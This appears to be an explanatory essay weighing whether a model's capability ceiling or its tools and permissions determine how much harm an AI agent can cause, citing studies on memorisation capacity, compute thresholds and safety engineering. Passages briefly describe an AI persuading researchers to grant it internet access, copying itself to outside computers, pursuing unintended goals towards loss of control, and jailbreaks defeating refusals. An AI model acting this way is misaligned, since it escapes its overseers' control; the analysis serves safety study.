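# Does a model's capability ceiling or its tool interface determine the harm it can cause?

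## What a capability ceiling and a tool interface are

An AI agent is a trained neural network joined to software that lets it take actions such as reading files, running programs, sending messages or spending money. An agent's capability ceiling is the most that the network can do when people prompt it well and give it enough time and equipment. Its tool interface is the set of calls through which the network can read from the world or change it. Both affect how much harm an agent can cause, but researchers in AI safety and computer security disagree over which one determines it, partly because they use "determines" in different senses.

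A firm might use one language model in three places. In a chat window, the model only answers questions from staff. In the sales office, it can also read the customer database but not change it. In the accounts department, it can write to the database and call a payment service that sends money to suppliers. The model's weights are identical in all three places, and the same question with the same instructions would get much the same answer. In the chat window, a wrong account number misleads one reader, who may notice the error, but in the accounts department it can send money to the wrong account. In the sales office, the model's replies can leak customer records.

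Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that identical models can have different risk profiles. They caution that read-only access, the middle case, prevents a model from modifying anything directly, but the model can still cause harm if people act on its output or if that output feeds a system with broader permissions.

### The model

Strictly, a model is an architecture and its parameters. The parameters, usually called weights, are numbers that set the strength of the connections between the network's nodes. Training adjusts them example by example to improve the outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes the model from the product around it. In its example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing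 and web access.

A model's weights usually stay the same after training. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) classifies weights as part of the model partly for this reason, with an exception for models that keep learning after deployment. "Fixed weights" means that nothing a user types or the agent does changes the network. An agent can write a note to a file and read it the next day, but this changes only the file.

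A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In one forward pass, the input goes through every layer once and the network produces a probability for each possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The architecture and the length of the input fix how much arithmetic goes into each new token, so a small network can do only a little in a single pass. Chain of thought relaxes that limit by having the model write out intermediate steps before its answer, each of which becomes input for later passes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from later training stages and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from size alone. A network's ability in one pass is therefore a poor guide to what it can do if it can write ten thousand tokens first.

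The context window is the number of tokens the network can take in at once, counting instructions, documents, tool results and its own earlier output. Text outside the window has no effect on the next token. A model with a short window may be unable to use an interface at all. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR ran most models in a basic set-up that offered Python and Bash commands. GPT-2's window was too short for this, so METR assigned it a score of zero on the two task suites that required the set-up.

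### The software around the model

A network only outputs tokens. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes the scaffold, also called a harness, as the software that converts those outputs into real-world actions. *SIA* (2026) defines it as every fixed part of an agent except the weights. This includes the system prompt (standing instructions that precede every request), the code that detects a tool request in the model's output and passes it to the right program, and the code that extracts the final answer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead lists harness and scaffold as separate parts, and treats the loop they make possible as the defining feature of an agent. In this loop, the model proposes a step, the software carries it out, the result goes back into the context window, and the model uses it to propose the next step.

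A tool is a function that the scaffold will run when the model requests it. An actuator is whatever turns the model's output into an effect, such as a payment service, a command line or a motor. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024) counts monitors and the people looking at them among the physical interfaces. By that account, a person reading a chat window is also an actuator.

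Having a tool differs from having permission to use it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a social media site. An AI system may be able to reach the site and read posts but lack permission to publish, or it may have permission to publish but no way to reach the site. How much a permission limits harm depends largely on what enforces it. If the database server rejects every attempt to write, the sales-office model cannot alter a record through that connection, however it behaves. If the only barrier is a line in the system prompt asking the model not to alter records, the limit is only as reliable as the model's compliance with that instruction.

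Resource limits cap an agent's use of tokens, time and money, the number of actions it takes, and the number of copies of itself it runs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists several as parts of a harness, including limits on processor use, memory, disk space and elapsed time for each process. In the accounts department, a daily spending cap on the payment service is a similar limit.

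### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

The question of what a model "can" do is incomplete. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) treats claims about what a model can do as sentences of the form "M is able to φ". Linguists and philosophers call phrases such as "can" and "is able to" ability modals, and whether a sentence containing one is true depends on what the speaker holds constant. For example, a pianist on a desert island can play the piano if we consider only her skill, but not if we also consider that the island has no piano.

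Sharkey and colleagues, at the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, use affordances to separate the senses of capability. Affordances are the environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world that are available to a system. Absolute capabilities are the behaviours a system could exhibit given any hypothetical set of affordances, whether or not it could obtain them. Contextual capabilities are the behaviours it could exhibit with the affordances it has now. Reachable capabilities include the contextual ones, plus whatever the system could do with affordances it could eventually obtain from its present position.

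In their first example, a trained chatbot that sits unloaded in cold storage has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, but not the contextual or reachable capability, since it can do nothing to get itself loaded. In their second, a model such as GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers. If it has a web browser, it could navigate to a calculator, so the addition is a reachable capability but not a contextual one.

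A little notation makes the structure plain. Let C(s, A) be what system s can do with affordances A, and let R(s, A) be the collection of affordance sets that s could come to have if it starts from A, with A itself included. Then:

- contextual capabilities = C(s, A);
- reachable capabilities = everything in C(s, A′) for some A′ in R(s, A);
- absolute capabilities = everything in C(s, A′) for some A′ whatever.

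Each set contains the one above it. In the calculator example, six-digit addition counts as an absolute capability because some set of affordances makes it possible, even though the network cannot do the sum unaided. A limit on what the weights can compute is therefore not necessarily a limit on absolute capability.

Capability also differs from propensity, which is a system's tendency to express one behaviour rather than another. For example, GPT-3.5 usually refused requests for harmful content, but users found prompts (jailbreaks) that got round the refusals and so showed that the model could produce such content.

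A model's capability ceiling is the upper limit of what it can do. Stix and colleagues define capabilities as what a system can do when "optimally elicited and sufficiently resourced", and say that how close it comes to its ceiling in practice depends partly on its affordances. Elicitation means bringing out a model's best performance through better prompts, further training or better tools. Sharkey and colleagues note that a behavioural test can show that a behaviour is among a system's absolute capabilities but cannot conclusively rule one out, so every measured score is a lower estimate of the ceiling.

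The most debated part of the framework is the claim that absolute capabilities and available affordances are orthogonal, meaning that either can change while the other stays the same. While a network trains on a fixed body of text, its absolute capabilities may grow a great deal, but its affordances stay close to zero because it can only output predictions for the current batch of data. Connecting a finished model to a browser increases its affordances without changing its absolute capabilities. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that an increase in either calls for more auditing. They count a system's tools, the number of people it reaches, and the guardrails around it as part of its affordances. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) adds that a developer may grant affordances intentionally, by deciding to deploy a system, or unintentionally, through poor security.

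The two quantities are orthogonal by definition, but they may still be related in practice. Sharkey and colleagues expect a positive correlation at high levels of capability, because powerful systems attract thieves and may become able to copy themselves to outside computers. They also describe a system that can act only through a terminal shared with researchers but, if capable enough, may persuade them to grant it internet access. The notation above includes s in R(s, A) because what a system can reach depends on how capable it already is.

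The boundary between the axes is unclear in some cases. Sharkey and colleagues study systems, which include prompts and some retrieval databases as well as weights. They hold that a system prompt containing the manual for a piece of hacking software can give the system abilities that the bare model lacks, and they count this as a change in absolute capability. They count a browser through which the model could find the same manual as an affordance. The two changes may have much the same effect on the harm the system can cause.

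*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) uses "capabilities" to mean the actions, such as running code, that a system can carry out with the tools it has. This is close to what Sharkey and colleagues call contextual capability. Adding a browser therefore increases an agent's capabilities in the paper's sense, but not its absolute capabilities in Sharkey and colleagues' sense.

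### The rival claims and the word "determines"

The 2026 review *Externalization in LLM Agents* describes how developers first treated capability as a property of a model's weights, then of its prompts and context, and now increasingly of the infrastructure it runs on. Views about harm differ in a similar way.

Some argue that a small model with fixed weights cannot cause catastrophic harm, whatever tools it has, because it can store only a limited amount of information, which researchers have tried to measure per parameter, and can compute only a limited amount in each pass. Others focus on what the model can access. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) assumes that agents are benign but fallible and that their infrastructure works as designed, and identifies the fundamental problem as agents having more authority than their tasks need. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) makes the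 more cautious claim that many failures depend both on whether someone induces the model to act and on which resources the action can reach. Stix and colleagues base policy advice on affordances because experts do not yet agree on which capabilities would be dangerous. Still others argue that capable models widen their own access, so an assessor who measures model and interface separately will misjudge the interface.

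"Determines" has at least three senses in these claims. Let H(m, a) be the worst harm that model m can cause with affordances a over a stated period.

A factor may determine harm by setting an upper bound on it. The model sets one if H(m, a) never exceeds some figure B(m), whatever the interface a, and the interface sets one if H(m, a) never exceeds some figure L(a), whatever the model m. If both bounds exist, the lower one applies. As an invented example, suppose the most a firm could lose through a weak model is £1,000, and through a strong one £100,000. The payment service caps losses at either £500 or £50,000, and the worst loss equals whichever limit is lower. Under the £500 cap, the worst loss is £500 with either model. With the weak model, raising the cap to £50,000 only doubles the worst loss, to £1,000. A £50,000 loss requires both the strong model and the high cap.

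The view from capacity requires this sense, and it requires B(m) to lie below catastrophe, since a higher bound would not rule catastrophe out. The view from access can justify trusting a restricted agent only if L(a) holds even for models clever enough to find flaws in the restriction. The claim that models widen their own access implies that the affordances an agent starts with are the wrong ones to put into the formula.

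A factor may instead be necessary for harm. Both the capability ceiling and the tool interface are, because a model causes no harm if nobody runs it or if its output reaches no person or machine. This is a reason to work on either factor, but it doesn't show which matters more.

Or a factor may explain most of the difference between cases. Which factor does so depends on the cases compared. The firm's three deployments share a model, so the interface accounts for all the difference among them. If a laboratory tested ten models in one sandbox, the model would account for all the difference. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) gives a real example, in which one 27-billion-parameter model completed the same software task under every scaffold tested, at costs that varied 139-fold. The paper concludes that the model was never the constraint. That conclusion is sound for this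 task, but the model could already do the task, so the result cannot show what a scaffold adds when a task is beyond the model.

### Error, misuse and the pursuit of a goal

The answer may also depend on how the harm happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates malicious use from malfunctions, and among malfunctions it distinguishes unreliability from loss of control. Stix and colleagues also distinguish misalignment, where a system's goals differ from what people intended, from "pure malfunction", where the system fails to work.

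A model needs little capability to cause harm by mistake. The accounts model might misread an invoice and pay ten times the sum, or delete the wrong table. A weaker model may make such mistakes more often than a strong one, and a single tool call is enough. Stix and colleagues give the example of a rare string of characters that led early GPT models to explain the word "distribute" instead. This is merely odd in a chat window, but a similar mistake in a system that issues commands can do whatever those commands can do. The interface therefore seems more likely than the capability ceiling to set the limit on harm from mistakes.

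In misuse, a person supplies the goal and often much of the plan. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that the system may be working as intended and may need little autonomy. The person also brings affordances that no deployer lists, such as money, accomplices or a laboratory. Where developers publish the weights, users can build the interface themselves, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall such a model or confine it to monitored settings. Restricting tools then prevents less harm, and what matters is how much the model adds to what the person could already do, which may be a good deal even if it only produces text.

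The remaining route is a model's own pursuit of a goal, meaning that its outputs keep steering towards a result that neither developer nor user intended, even when obstacles arise. This does not imply consciousness. Stix and colleagues hold that loss of control requires both some malfunction, misaligned or pure, and access that the system already has or could acquire. Sienicki and Sienicki add strategic competence, the ability to anticipate people's responses and adapt to them. A low capability ceiling probably protects better on this route than on the others, because a model that loses track of a plan after a few steps is unlikely to get past anyone who is trying to stop it. A model that can keep track of the plan should be judged by its reachable capabilities, which may be much greater than its initial tools indicate.

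## The view that a small network's capacity caps the harm

A network with a few thousand weights cannot plan a cyberattack, whatever tools an engineer connects to it. The view from capacity extends this claim to much larger networks that still count as small. It holds that if model m is small, B(m), the upper bound on the harm m can cause through any interface, is below catastrophe. If so, regulators could leave small models alone, and a firm could give them broad permissions without risking a catastrophe.

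The argument has four steps:

1. A network has finitely many weights of finite precision, so it holds a finite amount of information.
2. One forward pass does a bounded amount of arithmetic, in a bounded number of successive layers.
3. Catastrophic harm, such as an engineered pandemic, requires broad knowledge and a long plan that survives setbacks.
4. A small enough model therefore cannot cause it.

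Chain of thought weakens the argument's second step because it lets a model do more computation before it answers. By a common rule of thumb, a forward pass takes about two operations per weight, so a model with 4 billion weights does about 8 billion operations per token and about 80 trillion over 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Results in circuit complexity prove that networks with a fixed number of layers can't solve certain problems in a single pass. The argument therefore depends mainly on how much the weights can store and on what a catastrophe requires.

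The claim that a catastrophe requires broad knowledge and long planning is hard to test. It is more plausible for a model that pursues a goal alone than for accidents or misuse, and so is the claim that a low capability ceiling offers protection.

The conclusion also doesn't give a regulator or a firm the number it needs. Some size is certainly too small to cause the harm, but the four steps don't establish what that size is. Researchers have come closest to providing a number for storage.

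### The counting bound

Suppose a network has N parameters, each stored in b bits. Its weights then form a string of Nb bits, and there are 2^(Nb) such strings. For a fixed architecture, each string gives exactly one function from input text to next-token probabilities, though different strings may give the same function. The architecture can therefore represent at most 2^(Nb) functions, however it is trained.

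This limits how much the network can store. For an engineer to be able to load any file of K bits into the weights and get it back exactly, each of the 2^K possible files needs a different function, so K cannot exceed Nb. For 4 billion parameters of 16 bits each, Nb is 64 billion bits, or 8 gigabytes (GB). No training method could reliably fit 9 GB of random data into that network.

The bound rules out less than this example suggests. The number 2^(64 billion) has about 19 billion digits, and the count shows only that some functions are missing from the collection, not which ones. A multiplication table for 20-digit numbers has about 10^40 entries, so no network could store it as a list, yet a program of a few lines can compute every entry. To prove that a small network cannot do some harmful thing, one would have to show that the behaviour has no short description, and counting cannot show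 this for planning or persuasion.

### How much trained networks store

Trained networks store much less than the counting bound allows. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks from scratch on short biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. Because the values were random, the researchers knew how much information the biographies contained. A birth date picked from 67,200 possibilities takes about 16 bits, and one person's attributes take about 47 bits in total. From each network's accuracy, they calculated the fewest bits it must have stored and divided that by its number of parameters.

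The networks stored about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of sizes and shapes when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. At that rate, a network with 100 million parameters can store the facts about roughly four million of the invented people. When each fact appeared only 100 times, storage fell to 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the finished weights to 8 bits each did not reduce storage, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

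*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, using random tokens in place of facts. Each training sequence had 64 tokens picked from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. After training, the researchers calculated how many bits the model's predictions would save in writing down the whole dataset, and counted that saving as the amount memorised. As the dataset grew, this amount rose and then levelled off at the 3.6-bit figure.

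That figure comes from small networks, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. The full study covered models from 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, but the larger ones provided only an indirect check. Morris and colleagues used their capacity estimate to predict how well an attacker could tell whether a text had been in a model's training data, and most of the predictions were close to the results for models of about 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters. They describe 3.6 bits as a lower bound on capacity, because training may not find the best weights. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit weights doubles the counting bound, but it raised their measured average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

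In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) report a much lower figure, 0.785 bits per parameter. They adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to two-layer networks with roughly 5,600 to 20,700 parameters. Each training example consisted of four random tokens and a random label, and they counted only the label towards storage. They also trained with strong weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Both discourage memorising. The two studies counted different things and trained their networks differently, so the lower figure is not a failed replication of the 3.6-bit one. Together they suggest that bits per parameter depend on the training method as well as the architecture.

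For a model with 4 billion parameters, the sum at the highest measured rate is 4 billion × 3.6 = 14.4 billion bits. Dividing by 8 gives 1.8 billion bytes, or 1.8 GB. The same sum for the other rates gives:

| Basis of the estimate | Bits per parameter | Storage in 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Counting bound for 16-bit weights | 16 | 8 GB |
| Morris and colleagues, random tokens | 3.6 | 1.8 GB |
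| Allen-Zhu and Li, facts met 1,000 times | 2 | 1 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, facts met 100 times | 1 | 0.5 GB |
| Song and Ye, random labels | 0.785 | 0.4 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 0.35 GB |

The 1.8 GB figure assumes that the rate holds for a model 200 times larger than any measured. If it does, such a model could hold a lot of information. Allen-Zhu and Li roughly estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or about 1.75 GB. A 100,000-word technical manual is around 600 kilobytes of plain text, so 1.8 GB is equivalent to about 3,000 uncompressed manuals. A developer training a small model on a single dangerous subject would be unlikely to run out of capacity.

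Storage is a tighter limit on breadth. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its weights could hold 3.6 GB, or about one two-thousandth of that text. Rare details are the most likely to be lost. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, the network's capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20, even though each fact appeared 100 times in training. Putting a special token at the start of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of 2. A small model trained on ordinary web text is therefore likely to lack a lot of obscure technical detail, but a developer can do a lot to put that detail in the weights.

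### Recall of facts in released models

Random strings and invented people are very unlike ordinary training data. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested released models on 1,400 real facts at seven levels of obscurity. Many questions asked for an institution's founding year, or for a computer scientist's research field and one associated work or affiliation. Li chose facts that a model cannot work out from other facts, so a right answer usually means the weights contain the fact.

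Across 93 models with published weights, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, the total number of parameters predicted recall better than the number used at one time. Similarly, Allen-Zhu and Li had found that a network with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less than an ordinary one while using 8.8% of its parameters for each token.

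Longer reasoning raised accuracy by only 2.3 points on average across 30 pairs of models with and without a reasoning mode, and it didn't help with the most obscure facts. This supports the capacity view on one point, since a small model that lacks a fact usually cannot recover it by reasoning for longer.

The fit with size is partly a product of the test's design. Li sorted questions using six increasingly capable models and dropped those that a weaker model answered and a stronger one missed, which favours questions on which larger models do better. On SimpleQA, a factual test that was not filtered this way, size still accounts for 90% of the variation, but across only ten models. Cautious models also score badly because they decline to answer. Li notes that training a model to refuse can hide tens of percentage points of knowledge, so a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks dangerous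 information.

### Thresholds in law and company policy

Several governments have applied a related view by setting regulatory thresholds based on the computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

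These thresholds are based on training compute rather than model size, but in practice they exempt small models. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, like the one Morris and colleagues describe, needs about 7 × 10^23 operations, or about a fourteenth of the European threshold. A model with 4 billion parameters would have to train on more than 400 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

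Defenders of compute thresholds give both theoretical and practical reasons. The theoretical reason comes from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. In the form that Tan, Cui and colleagues (2026) give in *Condensing Law of Security Information*, a model's prediction error is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. Google DeepMind researchers fitted this formula to more than 400 models. More data shrinks the last term but leaves A/N^α unchanged, so a model of a given size has a minimum error however long it trains. Larger values of N and D reduce the error and also take more compute, which makes compute a rough indicator of ability. Tan and colleagues themselves doubt that larger is always better for security tasks,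 though their evidence on performance comes from only twelve models.

Compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and an outsider can check the figure against the chips and the running time. Evaluators can test capability only once a model exists. Defenders of compute thresholds also generally treat them as a filter for choosing which models to study more closely. The AI Act allows a provider to argue that a model above its threshold lacks high-impact capabilities, and it allows the European Commission to designate a model below it. Biden's order set a much lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. That lower threshold fits the storage results, since a model devoted to one subject needs less capacity than a model that covers everything.

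Company policies mostly test for capability directly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies in December 2025, nine of which set capability thresholds. Such a threshold describes something a model can do that would call for stronger safeguards. Common subjects are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

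Google DeepMind explains its thresholds most plainly. It first identifies the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines each threshold as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to do so. Testing a model against such a threshold assumes that catastrophe requires a certain level of ability. Microsoft prefers descriptive thresholds to numerical ones because it thinks these risks are not yet understood well enough to set fixed figures. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act asks developers to define risk tiers by capability, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.

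This evidence does not fully support the capacity view, because a policy that requires stronger safeguards for more capable models does not imply that a less capable model is safe with any tools. OpenAI's definition of its "Critical" level for biology even includes the interface: a model can qualify if someone can connect it to equipment that completes the work without human intervention. But OpenAI requires safeguards for Critical models during development, whatever its plans for deployment. In that respect, the policy treats capability as a source of danger before the company has decided which tools customers will get.

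### Whether stored facts limit skill

One objection to the capacity view is that the storage studies measured the wrong thing. Planning, programming and persuasion are skills, which a network may be able to represent compactly. Morris and colleagues make a related point about arithmetic. A model can correctly answer a sum it never saw in training, so the answer need not take up storage of its own.

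Song and Ye trained networks on division modulo a prime number p, in which a divided by b is the number that, multiplied by b, leaves remainder a after division by p. For p = 113, there are 12,656 valid questions, and the researchers trained the networks on half of them. Memorising that half as if the answers were random would take about 43,000 bits, or some 55,000 parameters at 0.785 bits per parameter. The smallest networks that mastered the task had slightly fewer parameters, and they also correctly answered nearly all the questions that the researchers had held back. They had learned a method for the whole task that needed fewer parameters than memorising half the answers.

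Limited capacity may even encourage this kind of learning. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. When the training data exceeded that capacity, the models memorised less of each passage and improved on text they had not seen. One explanation is that a full network has to share information between examples, which leads it to learn general patterns.

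A defender of the capacity view can reply that skills also take up parameters. Li divides a model's parameters into those for facts, those for procedures such as reasoning and tool use, and those for language. The counting bound applies to all three together, so a small enough network must run short of capacity for at least one. This is true, but Li's division is conceptual, and the storage studies give no figure for how many bits the ability to plan a long operation takes up, so nobody can derive a limit on planning from 1.8 GB.

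The better reply is that harmful projects need facts as well as skill. An attack on a particular power station depends on details of that station that a model cannot deduce from general principles. The limit on stored facts is therefore a real obstacle for a model working alone with no documents. It is a much weaker obstacle if the model has a search tool or a file of notes, because these can supply facts that the weights lack. In cases of misuse, the person giving the instructions may also supply the missing facts.

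### Growth in ability at a fixed size

A further objection is that models of the same size keep improving. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), by a group at Tsinghua University, defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number it actually has. A model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 8 billion has a density of 2. Using 29 openly available models, the group fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density over time and found exponential growth.

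Tan and colleagues report that density doubles every 3.3 months, and Li gives about 3.5. At Li's rate, density would increase about 11-fold in a year, so a model with 4 billion parameters could match one from a year earlier with over 40 billion.

This rate probably exaggerates the long-run trend. Li illustrates it with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on reasoning tasks. That is a tenfold gain in about three years, whereas doubling every 3.5 months would produce more than a thousandfold gain. *Densing Law of LLMs* also acknowledges that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute capability. Its estimates depend on widely used benchmarks, and developers may tune their models for these.

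Individual scores do show, however, that small models have become more capable. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has collected results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions on which guessing would score about 25%. Mistral 7B, released in October 2023, scored 18%. EXAONE Deep, released in March 2025 with 7.8 billion parameters, scored about 63%. The two models have nearly the same number of parameters, so their storage limits should be close. A limit on harm inferred from the first model's abilities would have been badly wrong for the second.

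Size still matters in these results. In August 2025, a Tencent model with about 4 billion parameters scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, a demanding test, close to the 60% scored by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of October 2024. But on MMLU-Pro, which covers a wider range of subjects, the Tencent model scored 52% and Claude scored 77%.

Epoch AI estimated from the same data that models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautions that the real lag may be somewhat longer because developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks. The data end in August 2025. In 2026, Epoch AI found that the best models with published weights had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January. That comparison includes many models too large for a home computer, so it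 measures how quickly capabilities spread rather than how much capability fits into a small network.

Li's data, which run to June 2026, again provide the more direct evidence on growth at a fixed model size. Scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 2 percentage points a month, and scores on MMLU-Pro by about 0.8. Recall of obscure facts rose by only 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, whereas the densing law predicts about 1.3. Better training has apparently made models of a given size better at reasoning without adding much to the facts they can recall.

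This result supports only part of the capacity view. The number of parameters does seem to limit how many facts a network can store, and that limit has held steady for nearly three years. But it does not set the limit on reasoning, at least at the sizes and dates that researchers have studied. Density cannot keep doubling every 3.5 months forever, because after ten years a network with one parameter would match a present-day network with 20 billion. The counting bound is too loose to show when the growth must stop.

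Defenders can keep the view if they apply the cap to a particular trained model instead of a parameter count. Releasing a better model of the same size does not change the weights of the old one, so its B(m) stays the same. An assessor must then estimate B(m) by testing each new model, and tests give only a lower estimate of what a model can do. The estimate also no longer holds if someone trains the model further, which anyone with a copy of the weights can do. Compute thresholds have the same problem as parameter counts, because a fixed number of operations produces more ability as methods improve. The AI Act accounts for this by letting the European Commission amend its threshold in response to better algorithms or more efficient hardware.

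## The view that tools, permissions and context set the harm

An engineer can sometimes firmly limit what a model's outputs can affect, for example by capping payments in a payment service, even when nobody can establish the model's capability ceiling. Proponents of the access view start from such limits. They argue that the tools, permissions and setting around a model determine how much harm it can cause, and that most safeguards belong there.

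People hold this view for different reasons. Some critics of AI policy argue that a model cannot tell good uses from bad ones. Safety engineers argue that no component is safe or unsafe by itself. Computer security specialists try to limit damage by restricting what a program may do.

### Why a model cannot judge how people use it

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without specifying a context. Their clearest example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may do no more than mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a document. The harm is in the document, which the fraudster never shows the model, so the model could not reliably refuse to write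 phishing emails without refusing to write emails at all.

The argument applies whenever facts outside the request determine whether an output is harmful. Someone who intends harm can leave those facts out, so the model receives the same words from a fraudster as from a marketing department. Better training does not solve this, because the information is not in the prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the problem from jailbreaks, which break a model's rules and which developers might eventually fix.

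They extend the argument to disinformation. Even a model that never wrote anything false could help a propagandist, who could ask it for accurate summaries of real news stories and then add misleading context. They cite research on social media in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. In biology, most questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask are about synthetic biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to guarantee that it didn't help.

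Narayanan and Kapoor compare the search for a model that nobody can misuse to "trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things". They argue that defences should instead go where attackers use the output. For phishing, this means email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, which work equally well on emails that people write. They also favour monitoring accounts for misuse after the fact, because an analyst who can read hundreds of requests from one account has much more information than a model answering one of them.

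They allow exceptions. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model should refuse to produce it, and they put memorised copyrighted text in the same category. They also focus the essay on misuse and say the argument applies less strongly to accidents.

This is a good argument about where to put safeguards, but it does not show that a model's capability has little effect on harm. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want the red teams that attack systems to find weaknesses to also track what the newest models make possible. Their example is a model that could automate a whole cyberattack, from scanning social media profiles to hiding the traces. Such a model could do more damage than one that can only draft the email, even if both had the same tools.

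Their point about biology also depends partly on facts that can change. In 2024 they argued that information about pathogens was already online and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. By 2025, developers were less confident that their models added little. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or make biological weapons. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards as a precaution, which is not evidence that anyone received such help. But the concern was about what the model knew and could explain, which it could share through a chat window without any other tools.

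In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on the essay, contrasts two pictures of how AI might escape human control. In one, more capable models inevitably become more powerful, so the main task is to keep control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor do not assume that greater capability brings greater power, and they look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation. In their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe a long causal chain between gains in capability and effects on society, with benefits and risks arising when people deploy AI. If they are right, people can intervene at many points after a developer has trained a model.

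### How safety engineers assess a component

Engineers who work on aircraft, cars and medical devices have long assessed safety in the context where a system will be used. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call this "downstream" safety, in contrast to the "upstream" work of AI developers on general-purpose models. In one of their examples, a humanoid robot works first in a care home and then in a factory. In the care home it touches frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers must limit the force it can apply. In the factory the people most at risk are maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

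A downstream assessment starts with a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose. Engineers trace the hazard to basic faults that could cause it, such as a sticking valve, and add controls, such as duplicate parts, until the risk is acceptable. They present the result as a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. By that definition, a model with no application cannot have a complete safety case.

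Engineers have tried to assess parts separately. ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, lets them analyse a part as a "safety element out of context" before they know how it will be used. One of the three authors advised on such an analysis for an electric motor. It was more complex than analysing one actual design because it had to cover every arrangement, such as one motor at each wheel, one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, or motors at the back only. The same exercise is harder still for a language model, which has far more possible uses than a motor.

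Jeffrey Snover makes the point more bluntly in *AI Safety Is a Category Error*: "Systems can be safe or unsafe. Components cannot." He compares a model to a hard disk. A hospital that keeps its only copy of patient records on one disk has an unsafe system, but the same disk could be part of a safe system if the hospital copied the records across several data centres.

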